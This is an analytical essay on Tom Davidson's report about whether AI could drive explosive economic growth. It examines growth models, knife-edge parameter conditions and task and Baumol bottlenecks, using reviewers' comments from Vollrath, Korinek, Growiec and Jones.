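The inequality summarizes the whole account. The table uses the return of 0.32 from Bloom and co-authors' data. In the second row, capital has a 40% share in research as well as in production, in line with its recent share of income, so the research inputs that can be bought with output have a return of only 0.4 × 0.32.

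| Economy | Return to research inputs that output can buy | Share of production inputs that output cannot buy | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming economy in which population rises with output | 0.32 | up to 0.33 (land) | Borderline |
| Rich countries since about 1880, where only capital accumulates | 0.13 | 0.60 | No |
| AI does all research, people still make goods | 0.32 | 0.60 | No |
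| AI does research and makes goods, fixed inputs 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 | Yes |
| AI does research and makes goods, fixed inputs 40% | 0.32 | 0.40 | No |

In the second row, growth does not accelerate, but it can hold steady as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. Population growth caused only part of that rise. Davidson cites a 2014 estimate by John Fernald and Chad Jones that the growing share of people in research accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%.

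The first row is weaker support than Davidson suggests. He writes that models with an accumulable population "comfortably" produce accelerating growth even on the estimate by Bloom and co-authors. But Kremer's high-end estimate of land's share of output, which comes from sharecropping contracts, is one third, and the condition narrowly fails at that value. The condition holds easily if research was more productive in earlier times. Chad Jones's 2001 model fits the last 10,000 years best with a φ of 0.5, which gives a return of 2 if λ is 1.

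If φ was 0.5 for most of history and about −2 in the 20th century, growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, and the fall in fertility may have been incidental. Davidson replies that in these models, growth accelerates at either value of φ when population rises with output and is steady at either value when population grows independently of output, so the change in fertility matters more. His reply is strong for the case where population grows independently. It is weaker for the case where population rises with output, because the lower value of φ leaves little margin for acceleration if land's share was large.

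In Roodman's equations, research depends on the output society invests in it rather than on the number of people. Fitted to data from 10,000 BCE onwards, the equations imply that growth should have kept accelerating even after population stopped responding to output. It did not, and Davidson treats this as evidence that the fitted return to research is too high for modern times. Fitted only to data from 1000 CE onwards, the same equations give steady growth. This correction is reasonable, but it uses the modern record to choose the parameter, so that record can't also serve as an independent test.

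The timing fits rich countries better than the world as a whole. Income per person at the technological frontier has grown at a steady pace since about 1900, a generation after fertility began to fall. World output kept accelerating until after 1950, and world population growth didn't peak until 1968. Davidson can attribute the difference to poorer countries catching up and going through the transition later. He thinks the broad account, that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of modern incomes, is about 75% likely.

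### AI in research alone

Vollrath called the use of AI in research Davidson's best argument for explosive growth. In the usual models, he wrote, population growth limits the growth of ideas, and AI would remove that limit. If the stock of AI grows by 20% a year while the number of human researchers can grow by only 2%, productivity should grow about ten times as fast once AI does the research. He pointed out that this holds even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

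The formula λn/(1−φ) supports his claim, since the long-run growth of technology is proportional to n. With a return of 0.32, a research workforce that grows by 2% a year supports technology growth of about 0.65%, and one that grows by 20% supports 6.5%. Technology growth would take about 11 years to get halfway from the old rate to the new one. A tenfold rise is enormous by historical standards, but 6.5% is still well short of 30%. For productivity alone to grow at 30%, research input would have to grow by about 93% a year.

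The tenfold figure also assumes that AI does all the research. When humans do some of it, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates the growth of total research input as an average of the growth rates of each input, weighted by their shares of research spending. If AI and human researchers each accounted for half of spending, research input would grow by 11% a year, and productivity growth would rise 5.5-fold instead of tenfold.

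Another reviewer, whose comments are unsigned, reached a similar view after spending about seven hours on the report. The reviewer found semi-endogenous models the most plausible explanation of past growth, including the switch to steady growth around the Industrial Revolution, and thought it easy to get explosive growth by adding AI to them. The reviewer compared research to fishing in a pond that holds a large but finite number of ideas. AI might completely replace people in finding ideas, while people remain necessary for making things. If AI kept finding ideas at a high rate, the reviewer thought growth would surely exceed 2% and saw no reason to rule out 30%.

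This scenario leaves out the case in the table's third row, where people still account for 60% of production. The return to research would then have to exceed 0.6 for growth to keep accelerating, and 0.32 is far below that. Davidson reaches the same conclusion with more general equations: on reasonable parameter values, growth accelerates if AI replaces people in both research and production, but may not if it replaces them in only one.

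Vollrath's reasoning still holds despite this, because he does not need a loop in which output pays for ever more AI. He assumes that AI grows by 20% a year, whatever the reason. But if technology grows at 6.5% a year and people still account for 60% of production, output grows at roughly 11%. Paying for the growth in AI would then take a rising share of output, unless the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by about 8% a year. Vollrath does expect AI to become more capable over time, which would have the same effect as a fall in cost. His argument therefore depends on AI improving faster than the economy as a whole, as computers have long done. In his 2023 report, Davidson examined whether AI can sustain this by automating AI research.

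With a fixed φ, research gets harder at a predictable pace but always keeps producing new ideas. If the pond of ideas is finite, the fish eventually run out, φ falls as they do, and growth ends however much research input grows. The reviewer could imagine a few decades of explosive growth but doubted the very long-run curves because people can consume only so much.

### Models that take technological progress as given

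A reader who distrusts the idea equation can drop it and still get much faster growth. Suppose that technology makes machines more productive at a fixed rate, g_A, which the modeller takes from outside the model, and that α is the share of production that depends on machines. Davidson shows that output then grows in the long run at

α × g_A / (1 − α)

if the number of workers stays constant. With α at 0.4, output grows at two thirds of g_A. If machines take over all human work and only 10% of production depends on fixed inputs, α rises to 0.9 and output grows at nine times g_A. If g_A is 1.5% a year, growth goes from 1% to 13.5%, with no change in the pace of invention.

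Growth in this model settles at a new constant rate instead of accelerating, though that rate can be very high. In a 2001 model that inspired Davidson's version, Robin Hanson assumed that computer productivity doubles every two years and found that replacing all human labour with computers raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. In a model by William Nordhaus with constant returns and no fixed input, the growth rate itself rises exponentially as technology improves, but output stays finite at every date.

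Vollrath suggested that Davidson look at older work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, who found that an economy can keep raising output per person just by adding capital if capital replaces labour easily enough. Vollrath thought AI, perhaps in the form of robots, might make that possible and so achieve a similar result without faster productivity growth.

These models broaden Davidson's case because it no longer depends on one theory of where ideas come from. They also show how strongly growth depends on the fixed share. If people still accounted for a fifth of production because AI could not do certain tasks, α would be 0.7 instead of 0.9, and growth would be about 2.3 times g_A instead of nine times.

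### Whether AI counts as labour

Davidson often describes AI as a new kind of worker, because this makes the future resemble the past. Korinek said this interpretation may be "tenuous". He preferred to say only that an economy with advanced AI might have increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. Labour might simply become less important and capital more important.

Whether AI is called labour or capital doesn't affect the inequality, which depends only on what output can buy, but it matters a lot for the appeal to history. If AI is labour, an old feedback loop restarts, and the growth record before 1880 is a precedent of sorts. If AI is a kind of capital that makes labour less important, the economy enters new conditions. Korinek concluded that such structural changes make it dangerous to extrapolate from existing laws of growth. The equations may still be right, but their parameters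 come from a period when people did the research.

Growiec, another of the reviewers, had proposed a framework in 2020 that avoids the choice. He replaces capital and labour with hardware ("brawn"), which includes steam engines and labourers' muscles, and software ("brains"), which includes engineers' thinking and computer programs. Davidson credits the framework with giving a single explanation of pre-industrial growth, the Industrial Revolution and a "digital revolution" that has only just begun. AI needs no special category in this framework because it adds to the brains that an economy can buy.

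In Hansen and Prescott's model, an economy can move away from land-based production only once, which makes the Industrial Revolution a unique event. Growiec's framework allows a further transformation. That makes another acceleration easier to understand, but there is very little history against which to test the framework's account of the digital revolution.

### Watching for the condition

Korinek thought that growth models could not predict when transformative AI would arrive, but that economists could use them to track whether the economy is moving closer to increasing returns to accumulable inputs. If it moved steadily closer, a forecast might become possible.

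In Davidson's model of partial automation, with φ at −2, growth begins to accelerate once capital accounts for more than 75% of both production and research. Capital's share of income, an obvious gauge of this, was recently about 40%, and he reports that it has risen by 5% in 20 years. He thinks it is unlikely to pass 75% in the next couple of decades but possible by 2100. Even if the 5% means five percentage points, the share would take 140 years to reach 75% at that pace, so it could get there this century only if automation sped up a great deal.

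Davidson gives the gauge limited weight because the 75% threshold disappears in more general models, where machines can become better or worse substitutes for people. He thinks it lowers the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but doesn't much lower the chance after that. A sudden improvement in AI could also change what machines can do long before it affected the share of income that goes to their owners.

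## Whether steady exponential growth is a special case

In the model with cheap AI workers, growth is steady only if the two sides of an inequality happen to be equal. Under a knife-edge condition like this, a parameter has to take one exact value, and even a tiny departure from it eventually sends growth toward zero or infinity. Davidson found knife-edge conditions in many models of ordinary growth, which made him doubt that the 2% trend in rich countries will last until 2100.

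His argument runs as follows:

1. Models that explain where growth comes from usually give steady exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition.
2. In most of these models, there is no reason to expect the parameter to have the required value.
3. Semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, are the best exception. They get steady growth from an exponentially growing population, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow.
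4. So theory gives little reason to expect steady growth until 2100, and growth is more likely to slow down or speed up.

Davidson takes most of this from earlier critics. He expects growth economists to know the first premise already but doesn't expect most of them to draw his conclusion.

### Romer's exact parameter

Paul Romer's 1990 model uses the idea equation with φ equal to 1, so the growth rate of technology is δ × L, a constant times the number of researchers. If that number stays the same, technology grows at the same rate forever.

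One effect behind φ is that past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and the other is that the supply of easy discoveries shrinks. Davidson sees no reason for the two to balance at exactly this value. He compares assuming they would to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the opponent a broken leg and expecting an even match.

With a constant research workforce and initial growth of g₀, the growth rate after t years is

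g₀ / (1 + (1−φ) × g₀ × t)

The table starts from 2% growth. Eighty years is roughly the distance from Davidson's report to 2100.

| φ | Growth rate after 80 years | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | Technology becomes infinite after 100 years |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | Technology becomes infinite after 500 years |
| 1 | 2% | Growth stays at 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | Growth falls to 1% after 500 years |
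| 0.5 | 1.1% | Growth falls to 1% after 100 years |
| −2.1 | 0.3% | Growth has already halved after 16 years |

Technology can keep improving without limit even as its growth rate tends to zero. With φ at 0.9, for example, it is about 1,000 times better after 500 years and continues to improve. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, notes that economists have sometimes confused a growth rate that tends to zero with an end to progress.

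The table also shows a gap in Davidson's argument. Growth stays at 2% forever only if φ is exactly 1, but any value between about 0.8 and 1.12 keeps growth between 1.5% and 2.5% for 80 years, which is long enough for a forecast to 2100. With a constant research workforce, growth would reach 30% in that time only if φ were about 1.58 or higher. A slight departure from Romer's value of 1, in either direction, therefore makes little difference this century.

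The economist Jonathan Temple made a similar point in 2003, warning against putting too much emphasis on the long-run properties of growth models. Growiec finds this only partly reassuring, because a different change to the equations could disrupt growth much sooner. He says nobody knows whether such changes would show up "in 5 or in 555 years".

The better reason to reject Romer's model is that its prediction failed. If φ is 1, doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. But the number of researchers has risen exponentially for decades, while income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate. The value of −2.1 that Davidson takes from Bloom and co-authors' data is far outside the range that would keep growth steady with a constant workforce.

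### Whether economists still use such models

Vollrath questioned Davidson's description of the field. He agreed that Romer's original model had a knife-edge condition and that other early models needed very particular assumptions that made little sense. But he said Romer's predictions had turned out to be wrong, and he didn't think economists still based their work on any of these models. The semi-endogenous models that replaced them work with any value of φ below 1.

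This is a fair criticism of premise 1 as a count of models, because the failure of several old models doesn't show that the best current theory is fragile. Many of Davidson's examples are old. One is Frankel's model, in which capital has exactly constant returns once firms' learning is included. Robert Solow said that anyone who expected that kind of luck would have to believe in the tooth fairy. Another old example is Robert Lucas's 1988 model, in which a person who knows twice as much must learn exactly twice as fast.

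But some exact-parameter models lasted longer than Romer's. In 1998 Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others published models in which a larger population develops more product lines. Researchers spread across these lines, so growth depends on the number of researchers per line, and doubling the population no longer doubles the growth rate. These models matter to the forecast because they allow 2% growth to continue even if the population stops growing.

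These models give steady exponential growth only if φ is still exactly 1 and the number of product lines rises in exact proportion to population. Small departures from the second condition change growth little. If the number of lines rose with population to the power 0.9, a doubling of population would raise growth only from 2% to 2.14%. The condition on φ is as strict as in Romer's model, but φ here describes the improvement of each product line, so an estimate for the whole economy doesn't test it directly. Growiec cites tests by Ha and Howitt in 2007 and by Madsen in 2008 that favoured this family of models, and he considers its assumptions at least approximately realistic. Vollrath may therefore have been too quick to dismiss models that need exact parameter values. The same tests are also evidence against the probability of about 75% that Davidson gives semi-endogenous theory.

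Peretto went further in 2020 with a model that he says gives steady growth without any knife-edge condition. Firms invest in improving their own technology, and this investment has increasing returns, which on their own would push output to infinity in finite time. However, profits attract new firms, which spreads research spending over more of them, so each one improves more slowly. In equilibrium, new firms appear just fast enough to keep growth steady.

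Davidson admires the model but doubts that it succeeds. It implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, although a few large companies dominate many industries. It also implies that a ban on new firms would lead to explosive growth. He suspects a hidden knife-edge in the fixed cost that each firm pays, which the model assumes to be proportional to the firm's technology. Peretto told him that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with technology to the power 0.9, and that the same was probably true of 1.1. Growiec also thought there must be a hidden condition. Nobody had worked out the mathematics to confirm this, and Davidson concedes that exact proportionality might be reasonable, because otherwise fixed costs might eventually make up either none or all of a firm's costs.

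Even if Peretto's model is wrong, it weakens premise 2, because incentives could hold an economy near a balance that looks like a coincidence in the equations. Vollrath's example of his daughter's weight suggests the same thing. He remarked that the biology of growing up is "pretty knife-edge" too, because hormone levels have to be just right, yet children reliably stop growing. Davidson says Peretto's paper slightly raised his expectation of exponential growth.

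### The population assumption

Semi-endogenous models don't require an exact value of φ, but Davidson points out that they make another special assumption. Growth stays constant in these models only if population grows exponentially, which means that the number of people added each year must be exactly proportional to the existing population. If it were proportional to population to the power 0.9 instead, the population growth rate would gradually fall, as the growth rate of technology does in the table above.

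Chad Jones defended the assumption as the biological fact that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow was doubtful, because he thought birth rates could well depend on the size of the population and that fertility in rich societies is a social matter. Growiec sides with Solow, noting that an isolated animal population usually follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as the population reaches the limit its environment can support.

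Vollrath didn't think this was a knife-edge in the same sense as in the early models, which needed an unobservable parameter to have exactly the right value. Semi-endogenous models link productivity growth to the growth of the research population, whether or not that population grows exponentially. If population growth falls, productivity growth should fall too. Vollrath saw this as a prediction of the theory that agrees with what economists have observed so far.

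He is right about how the model behaves. Long-run productivity growth is proportional to population growth, so a fall in population growth from 1% to 0.9% lowers productivity growth by a tenth rather than sending it to zero or infinity. Davidson similarly says that φ could drift between −3 and 1 over time without causing either extreme. He also calls the population assumption much less problematic than the others, since population grew roughly exponentially over the past century.

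By this point the two disagree mainly about a label. Both expect growth to slow if population growth slows and nothing else changes. The model offers no easy way to avoid this slowdown because, as Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) explain, it is hard to think of an input other than the number of people that the economy cannot produce and that could keep growing forever. They also argue that theories like Romer's are more general than they appear. The slowdown could be large. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Kruse-Andersen, based on a semi-endogenous model, in which income per person grows by only 0.45% a year on average until 2100. That projection doesn't account for slower population growth.

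The theory fits the recent past less well. World population growth halved between 1968 and 2020, but economic growth in rich countries showed no comparable fall. Davidson answers that research takes time to raise productivity and that growth has slowed since 2000. He thinks the growing share of people in research, better education and the arrival of more countries at the technological frontier could have made up for slower population growth. Women and people of colour also gained access to jobs that had been closed to them, and he cites an estimate by Hsieh and co-authors that better use of talent can explain more than 20% of the rise in American incomes since 1950.

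These explanations are plausible, but they make the steady trend partly an accident, because several temporary gains happened to offset a fall in population growth. Korinek similarly suggested that separate processes might have produced a constant rate by chance. The explanations also make the theory hard to test, because some offsetting change can explain almost any mismatch between population and income. Davidson accepts that good evidence on growth theories is very hard to find.

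### Whether exactness counts against a theory

Korinek objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that any theory that makes predictions imposes something like a knife-edge condition on a chaotic world. Newtonian physics, for example, places very strict restrictions on the data. He thought economists should ask whether a restriction is plausible and fits the evidence. He found Davidson's draft reasonably balanced on that question but wanted a stronger warning that the underlying relationships might change.

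Growiec's published work gives this objection mathematical support. He proved in 2007 that exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition in a wide class of models. His 2010 paper extends the result to any sufficiently smooth pattern of growth that a modeller specifies in advance, including growth that slows by a fixed rule, logistic growth, and growth whose rate rises exponentially. The central step of the proof starts with a model whose solution follows the chosen pattern exactly and adds a tiny constant to one of its equations. The old path no longer solves the new model.

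He also shows that adding a small term to any model of unlimited growth can change the long-run outcome. For example, a very small multiple of output squared makes almost no difference while output is low, but eventually outweighs the other terms. If the added term is positive, output becomes infinite in finite time, and if it is negative, output stays below a ceiling.

These results rule out one version of Davidson's argument. If a knife-edge condition were enough to reject exponential growth, it would also be enough to reject Roodman's hyperbola, which is another exact curve. Growiec lists three responses to his theorems: ignore the infinite long run, stop using knife-edges to criticise models, or stop building models to match economy-wide patterns and start from data on individual behaviour. He doesn't choose among them. Korinek's position is close to the second.

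Growiec's theorem doesn't refute another version of the argument, because the theorem is about exact patterns and "growth slows down" isn't one. In Romer's equation with a constant workforce, growth slows if φ is below 1, accelerates if φ is above 1, and stays constant only if φ is exactly 1. Someone who knew only that φ could lie anywhere in a wide range would have good reason to doubt that growth will stay constant forever.

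Davidson doesn't claim that every knife-edge condition is a problem either, and he says Growiec helped him see why. Constant returns to labour, capital and land are an exact condition, but imagining every factory and its workers duplicated gives a good reason to accept it. Galor and Weil's model doesn't need a parameter to take an exact value, because changes in fertility keep growth steady. For other models, Davidson uses a test very close to Korinek's. He asks whether nearby values of the parameter are plausible, and he calls this "more of an art than a science".

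Newton's law of gravity passes the test easily. Under the law, the force falls with exactly the square of the distance, and measurements of the planets' orbits confirm that exponent very closely. Growth economics has no comparable confirmation that φ is exactly 1, since, as Growiec notes, no real data could ever rule out a slightly different value. On the evidence from Bloom and co-authors, Romer's value of 1 also fits the data poorly. Exponential population growth roughly fits the past century but is implausible for the next one.

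### What the argument supports

Korinek's test and Vollrath's reading of the models both lead to much of Davidson's conclusion without assuming that exactness is suspicious in itself. If semi-endogenous theory is right and population growth slows as projected, growth in income per person should slow too, unless something else enlarges the research workforce. That is a good reason not to treat 2% growth until 2100 as the prediction of economic theory.

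The term "knife-edge" overstates the case against roughly steady growth, because growth can stay steady for 80 years without a parameter taking an exact value. There could also be a stabilising mechanism like Peretto's that economists haven't found. Davidson allows for this, though his appendix puts the probability at about 20% in one place and about 25% in another.

The knife-edge argument gives even less support to faster growth. Davidson suggests that the steady period might be a transition from acceleration to slowdown, or a pause in a longer acceleration. Slower population growth would cause a slowdown without any new technology. A return to acceleration would need AI that can do the work of researchers and other workers, and the argument provides no evidence that such AI will arrive.

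## Bottlenecks in tasks and in goods

Jones thinks AI could be "really fantastic at very many things" and still do little for growth. He argues that as a technology improves, the economy depends increasingly on whatever that technology can't do. Vollrath reached a similar conclusion from how people spend their money. Such bottlenecks were the reviewers' main objection to Davidson's 2021 report, and the objection's strength depends on how much of the economy AI leaves unimproved.

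### Growth when machines can do everything

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. Economists call two inputs substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A production function with a constant elasticity is

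Y = [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The exponent ρ is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

Suppose the number of workers stays the same and nobody invents anything. With an elasticity above 1, output per machine falls as machines accumulate, but never below a^(1/ρ). Growth then never falls below s × a^(1/ρ) − δ, where s and δ are again the rates of investment and wear. If that minimum is positive, adding machines is enough to keep the economy growing forever. Vollrath had this kind of result in mind when he pointed Davidson to Solow and de La Grandville.

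With an elasticity below 1, output in the same function can't exceed (1−a)^(1/ρ) × L, however many machines the economy builds. If a is 0.4 and the elasticity is 2/3, an economy that starts with one unit of capital and one of labour can't produce more than 2.8 times its initial output.

The ceiling disappears if machines can do all the work that people do, as in Nordhaus's model. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones found that growth can explode if AI automates both production and the discovery of ideas. Jones therefore accepts the theory. In an interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he said that robots able to match people physically and mentally could produce "really rapid growth and higher standards of living", but he doubts that AI will be able to do everything.

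### Tasks that stay the same

To study partial automation, economists divide production into many tasks. In the simplest version, all tasks are equally important and total output is

Y = [average of x^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

where x is the output of a task and σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks are complements, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks toward zero as x grows. A task that AI does perfectly drops out of the average, and the remaining tasks determine the total.

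Suppose that every task starts with an output of 1, and AI then makes output infinite at all tasks except a share f. Total output rises from 1 to

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

which is finite as long as f is above zero. With an elasticity of ½, perfecting half of all tasks only doubles output. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an example from computer science, Amdahl's law, which has this elasticity. If a program consists of two steps that take equally long, making one of them instantaneous makes the program only twice as fast.

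### Jones's 50% and Davidson's fourfold rise

Davidson suggested that AI could supply expert services such as medical advice, teaching and therapy without much new infrastructure. He accepted that these services would eventually become too cheap to matter much for GDP, but expected very large gains first. Jones answered that even if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the calculation himself and got a fourfold rise.

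The formula gives either answer, depending on the elasticity:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output multiple if workers stay in their tasks | Output multiple if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.87 | about 100 | about 200 |

Davidson used 2/3, which he understood to be a standard value. Jones referred only to "the usual bottleneck parameter" and said he had made the calculation for another paper. Jones would have needed an elasticity of about 0.37 under this formula.

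But he may have used a different formula. The one above assumes that half of the tasks account for half of all costs. If machines already do half of the tasks more cheaply than people could, those tasks account for a smaller share. Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that perfecting tasks with a cost share of s multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at one third and an elasticity of ½, the result is exactly 1.5. Benjamin Jones uses the same three numbers in his 2025 paper, where machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the costs, with an elasticity of ½. Jones and Tonetti mention that Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu published a related result in 2024. This is a plausible source for the 50%, though Jones didn't show his working in the exchange.

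If it is the source, Jones and Davidson were answering different questions. Jones would have been imagining machines becoming perfect at tasks they already do, while Davidson imagined AI perfecting half of everything the economy now pays for. Davidson's question fits his report better, because he expects AI to take over work that people do today.

Both calculations leave out the workers' move to other tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* assumes that people and other inputs move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI takes over half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles every multiple in the table. Output then at least doubles even if the elasticity is close to zero, so an estimate of a 50% gain would be too low. The assumption is generous, though, because it implies that a displaced accountant is as good at the remaining jobs as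 the people already doing them.

These are one-time gains in the level of output. A fourfold gain is enough for about five years of 30% annual growth, and an eightfold gain for about eight. For such growth to last for decades, many more tasks would have to be automated. The same review calculates that automating 90% of tasks would raise output 100-fold at an elasticity of ½ if workers moved to the remaining tasks, enough for about 17 years of 30% growth. The review doesn't rely heavily on this result. It has no good estimate of how many tasks would remain, and it notes that the gain would be much smaller if AI did only a few times more work at each task instead of an unlimited amount.

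Davidson claimed that rapid growth could come before Baumol effects "really kick in". This puzzled Jones, who saw no reason for prices to fall later than output rose. Jones is right that there is no delay. As AI increases the output of a task, the price falls and the task immediately begins to matter less. But rapid growth doesn't require a delay. If the ceiling is four times present output, the economy still has to grow fourfold to reach it, and the growth rate depends on how quickly AI spreads.

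### Evidence on the elasticity

Davidson's value of 2/3 falls within the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that *Explosive growth from AI automation* takes from a 2020 study of the United States. But the study estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks is lower. When wages rise, firms use more machines for tasks that machines already do, and they also automate further tasks. The further automation makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it would be with a fixed set of automated tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are therefore an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks.

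They use 0.3, the average that a 2022 survey of published estimates recommends for capital and labour. Other recent estimates they cite range from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.3, perfecting half of all tasks would raise output by 35% if workers stay in their current tasks, even less than Jones claimed.

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to two cases. The first is software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI did everything that software now does, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of ½ and by less at 0.3. The second is work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they suppose accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. This calculation also leaves out the displaced workers. If they moved to the remaining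 tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be almost 80%.

They also offer a simple check that tasks are complements. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing replaced other tasks easily, firms would have spent a larger share of their income on it as its price fell. The share had risen during the 1990s, perhaps because computers were then spreading to new tasks faster than their price was falling. The evidence fits an elasticity below 1 but isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 2/3. Perfecting half of all tasks would raise output by a third if the elasticity is 0.3 and fourfold if it is 2/3.

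### The Baumol effect

A similar bottleneck appears in what people buy. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how an economy shifts toward sectors where productivity improves slowly. When a good becomes much easier to produce, its price falls, and people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it even if they buy more of it. This fall in spending share is called the Baumol effect. As its share falls, the good counts for less in overall growth, which increasingly depends on goods that are hard to produce more efficiently.

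Jones illustrated the effect of bottlenecks with corn. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Machines like this made food so cheap that agriculture fell from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, and further improvements hardly affect GDP. In computing, a more striking example, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year. The industry has grown explosively for decades, but American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Meanwhile people spend more of their income on things like health care and travel, where progress is slower.

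Vollrath gave the general rule that aggregate productivity growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by that product's share of spending. He imagined one product, A, that improves by 50% a year and another, B, that improves by 10%. If people want some of each, spending moves toward B as A gets cheaper, and aggregate growth falls toward 10%.

The speed of the fall depends on the elasticity, which Vollrath didn't specify. If prices fall in line with productivity, the ratio of spending on A to spending on B changes each year by a factor of

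[(1 + growth of B) / (1 + growth of A)]^(1−σ)

With an elasticity of ½, this is (1.1/1.5)^0.5, or about 0.86. If people start by spending equally on A and B, the economy develops as follows:

| Year | Share of spending on A | Aggregate growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 17% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |

Growth drops below 30% almost immediately, as Jones and Vollrath would expect. But after ten years the economy is about seven times as productive as it was at the start. The slow product also improves by 10% a year, far faster than the economy does today.

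In Vollrath's harsher example, A improves by 100% a year and B doesn't improve at all. With the same elasticity, growth falls from 50% to about 3% within ten years, and output can never rise above four times its initial level. Most of the increase comes in the first decade, when growth averages about 14% a year. So growth can be very fast for a while even when half of all goods never improve.

Vollrath recognized that his argument depends on some products improving slowly. If AI could raise productivity by at least 20% a year in every product, he wrote, growth would tend toward the slowest rate, which would still be 20%. He thought it unbelievable that AI would improve all products equally, but explosive growth doesn't require that. For it to last, the slowest-improving products would need to improve by about 30% a year, and others could improve faster.

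He also considered the possibility that products are substitutes, so that people would spend more on A as it got cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, A would take up 96% of spending after ten years and growth would approach 50%. Vollrath thought the historical evidence was against this, since manufacturing has shrunk as a share of output even though its productivity grew faster than that of services. He agreed with Davidson that military power might be an exception, because countries competing for influence might spend more on weapons as AI made them cheaper.

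### Travel and experiments

In the formulas, a task counts as solved once machines can do it cheaply. Jones argued that this isn't enough, because adding machines often doesn't produce more of what people want. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but the trip takes just as long, and more cars on the road could slow everyone down. Someone would have to invent a faster way to travel, so the bottleneck moves from production to research. He also doubted that more machinery would do much to improve a restaurant meal or the treatment of a broken bone.

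One reply is that people value other things besides speed. Understanding AI reports an example from Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*: flights could become much more comfortable even if planes can't fly much faster. That improvement would count as growth if statisticians measured it, although there may be a limit to how comfortable a flight can be.

Jones doubted that AI would greatly speed up research. In 2021 he didn't think the machine learning systems of the time were anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions, and he thought this would require a different kind of AI. By 2025 he was describing how researchers used AI to review literature, write code and build datasets, and asking what would follow if it became infinitely intelligent.

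Jones's other reason, which doesn't depend on the limits of AI, is that research needs new facts as well as new theories. Infinitely many theories can fit any set of observations, so someone has to gather data to distinguish between them, and experiments take time. If an AI system concluded that it needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, he wrote, the answer would take quite a while.

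His 2025 paper quantifies this by treating research as a set of tasks that a laboratory pays people or machines to do, with a fixed budget. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. With an elasticity of ½, making all the machines infinitely productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. The gain is larger than the 1.5 for the whole economy because the laboratory can spend what it saves on the remaining tasks. But many research machines are microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, which AI doesn't replace. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, the factor falls to 1.44.

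AI would matter much more if it took over researchers' own tasks. Progress would be four times as fast if infinitely productive machines did a quarter of the tasks that people now do, in addition to those machines already do, ten times as fast if they did about half, and 225 times as fast if they did 90%. Jones therefore expects large gains in fields like pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics.

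The elasticity of ½ comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of roughly ½. But their estimates describe how well members of a research team substitute for one another, so it is uncertain whether the same value applies to machines and people. As further evidence for a low elasticity, Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

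Faster initial growth may not last, because ideas get harder to find. If the return to research is 0.32, as Bloom and co-authors' data imply, a one-time 225-fold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about six times as good as it would otherwise be.

Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", since faster research in some industries still leaves the others behind. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.5% to 15% a year in only half of the economy, aggregate growth would start at about 8%. With an elasticity of substitution of ½ between the two halves, it would fall to about 4.5% after 20 years, as people spent more of their income on the slow half.

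### Moving on to new tasks and new goods

Davidson agreed with Jones that bottlenecks will eventually slow growth while AI is limited to services. But he asked whether a growing population of AI systems could turn to something else that people still value, such as inventing ways to extend life, or designing robots and controlling them on building sites. In the formulas, this would mean that f keeps shrinking.

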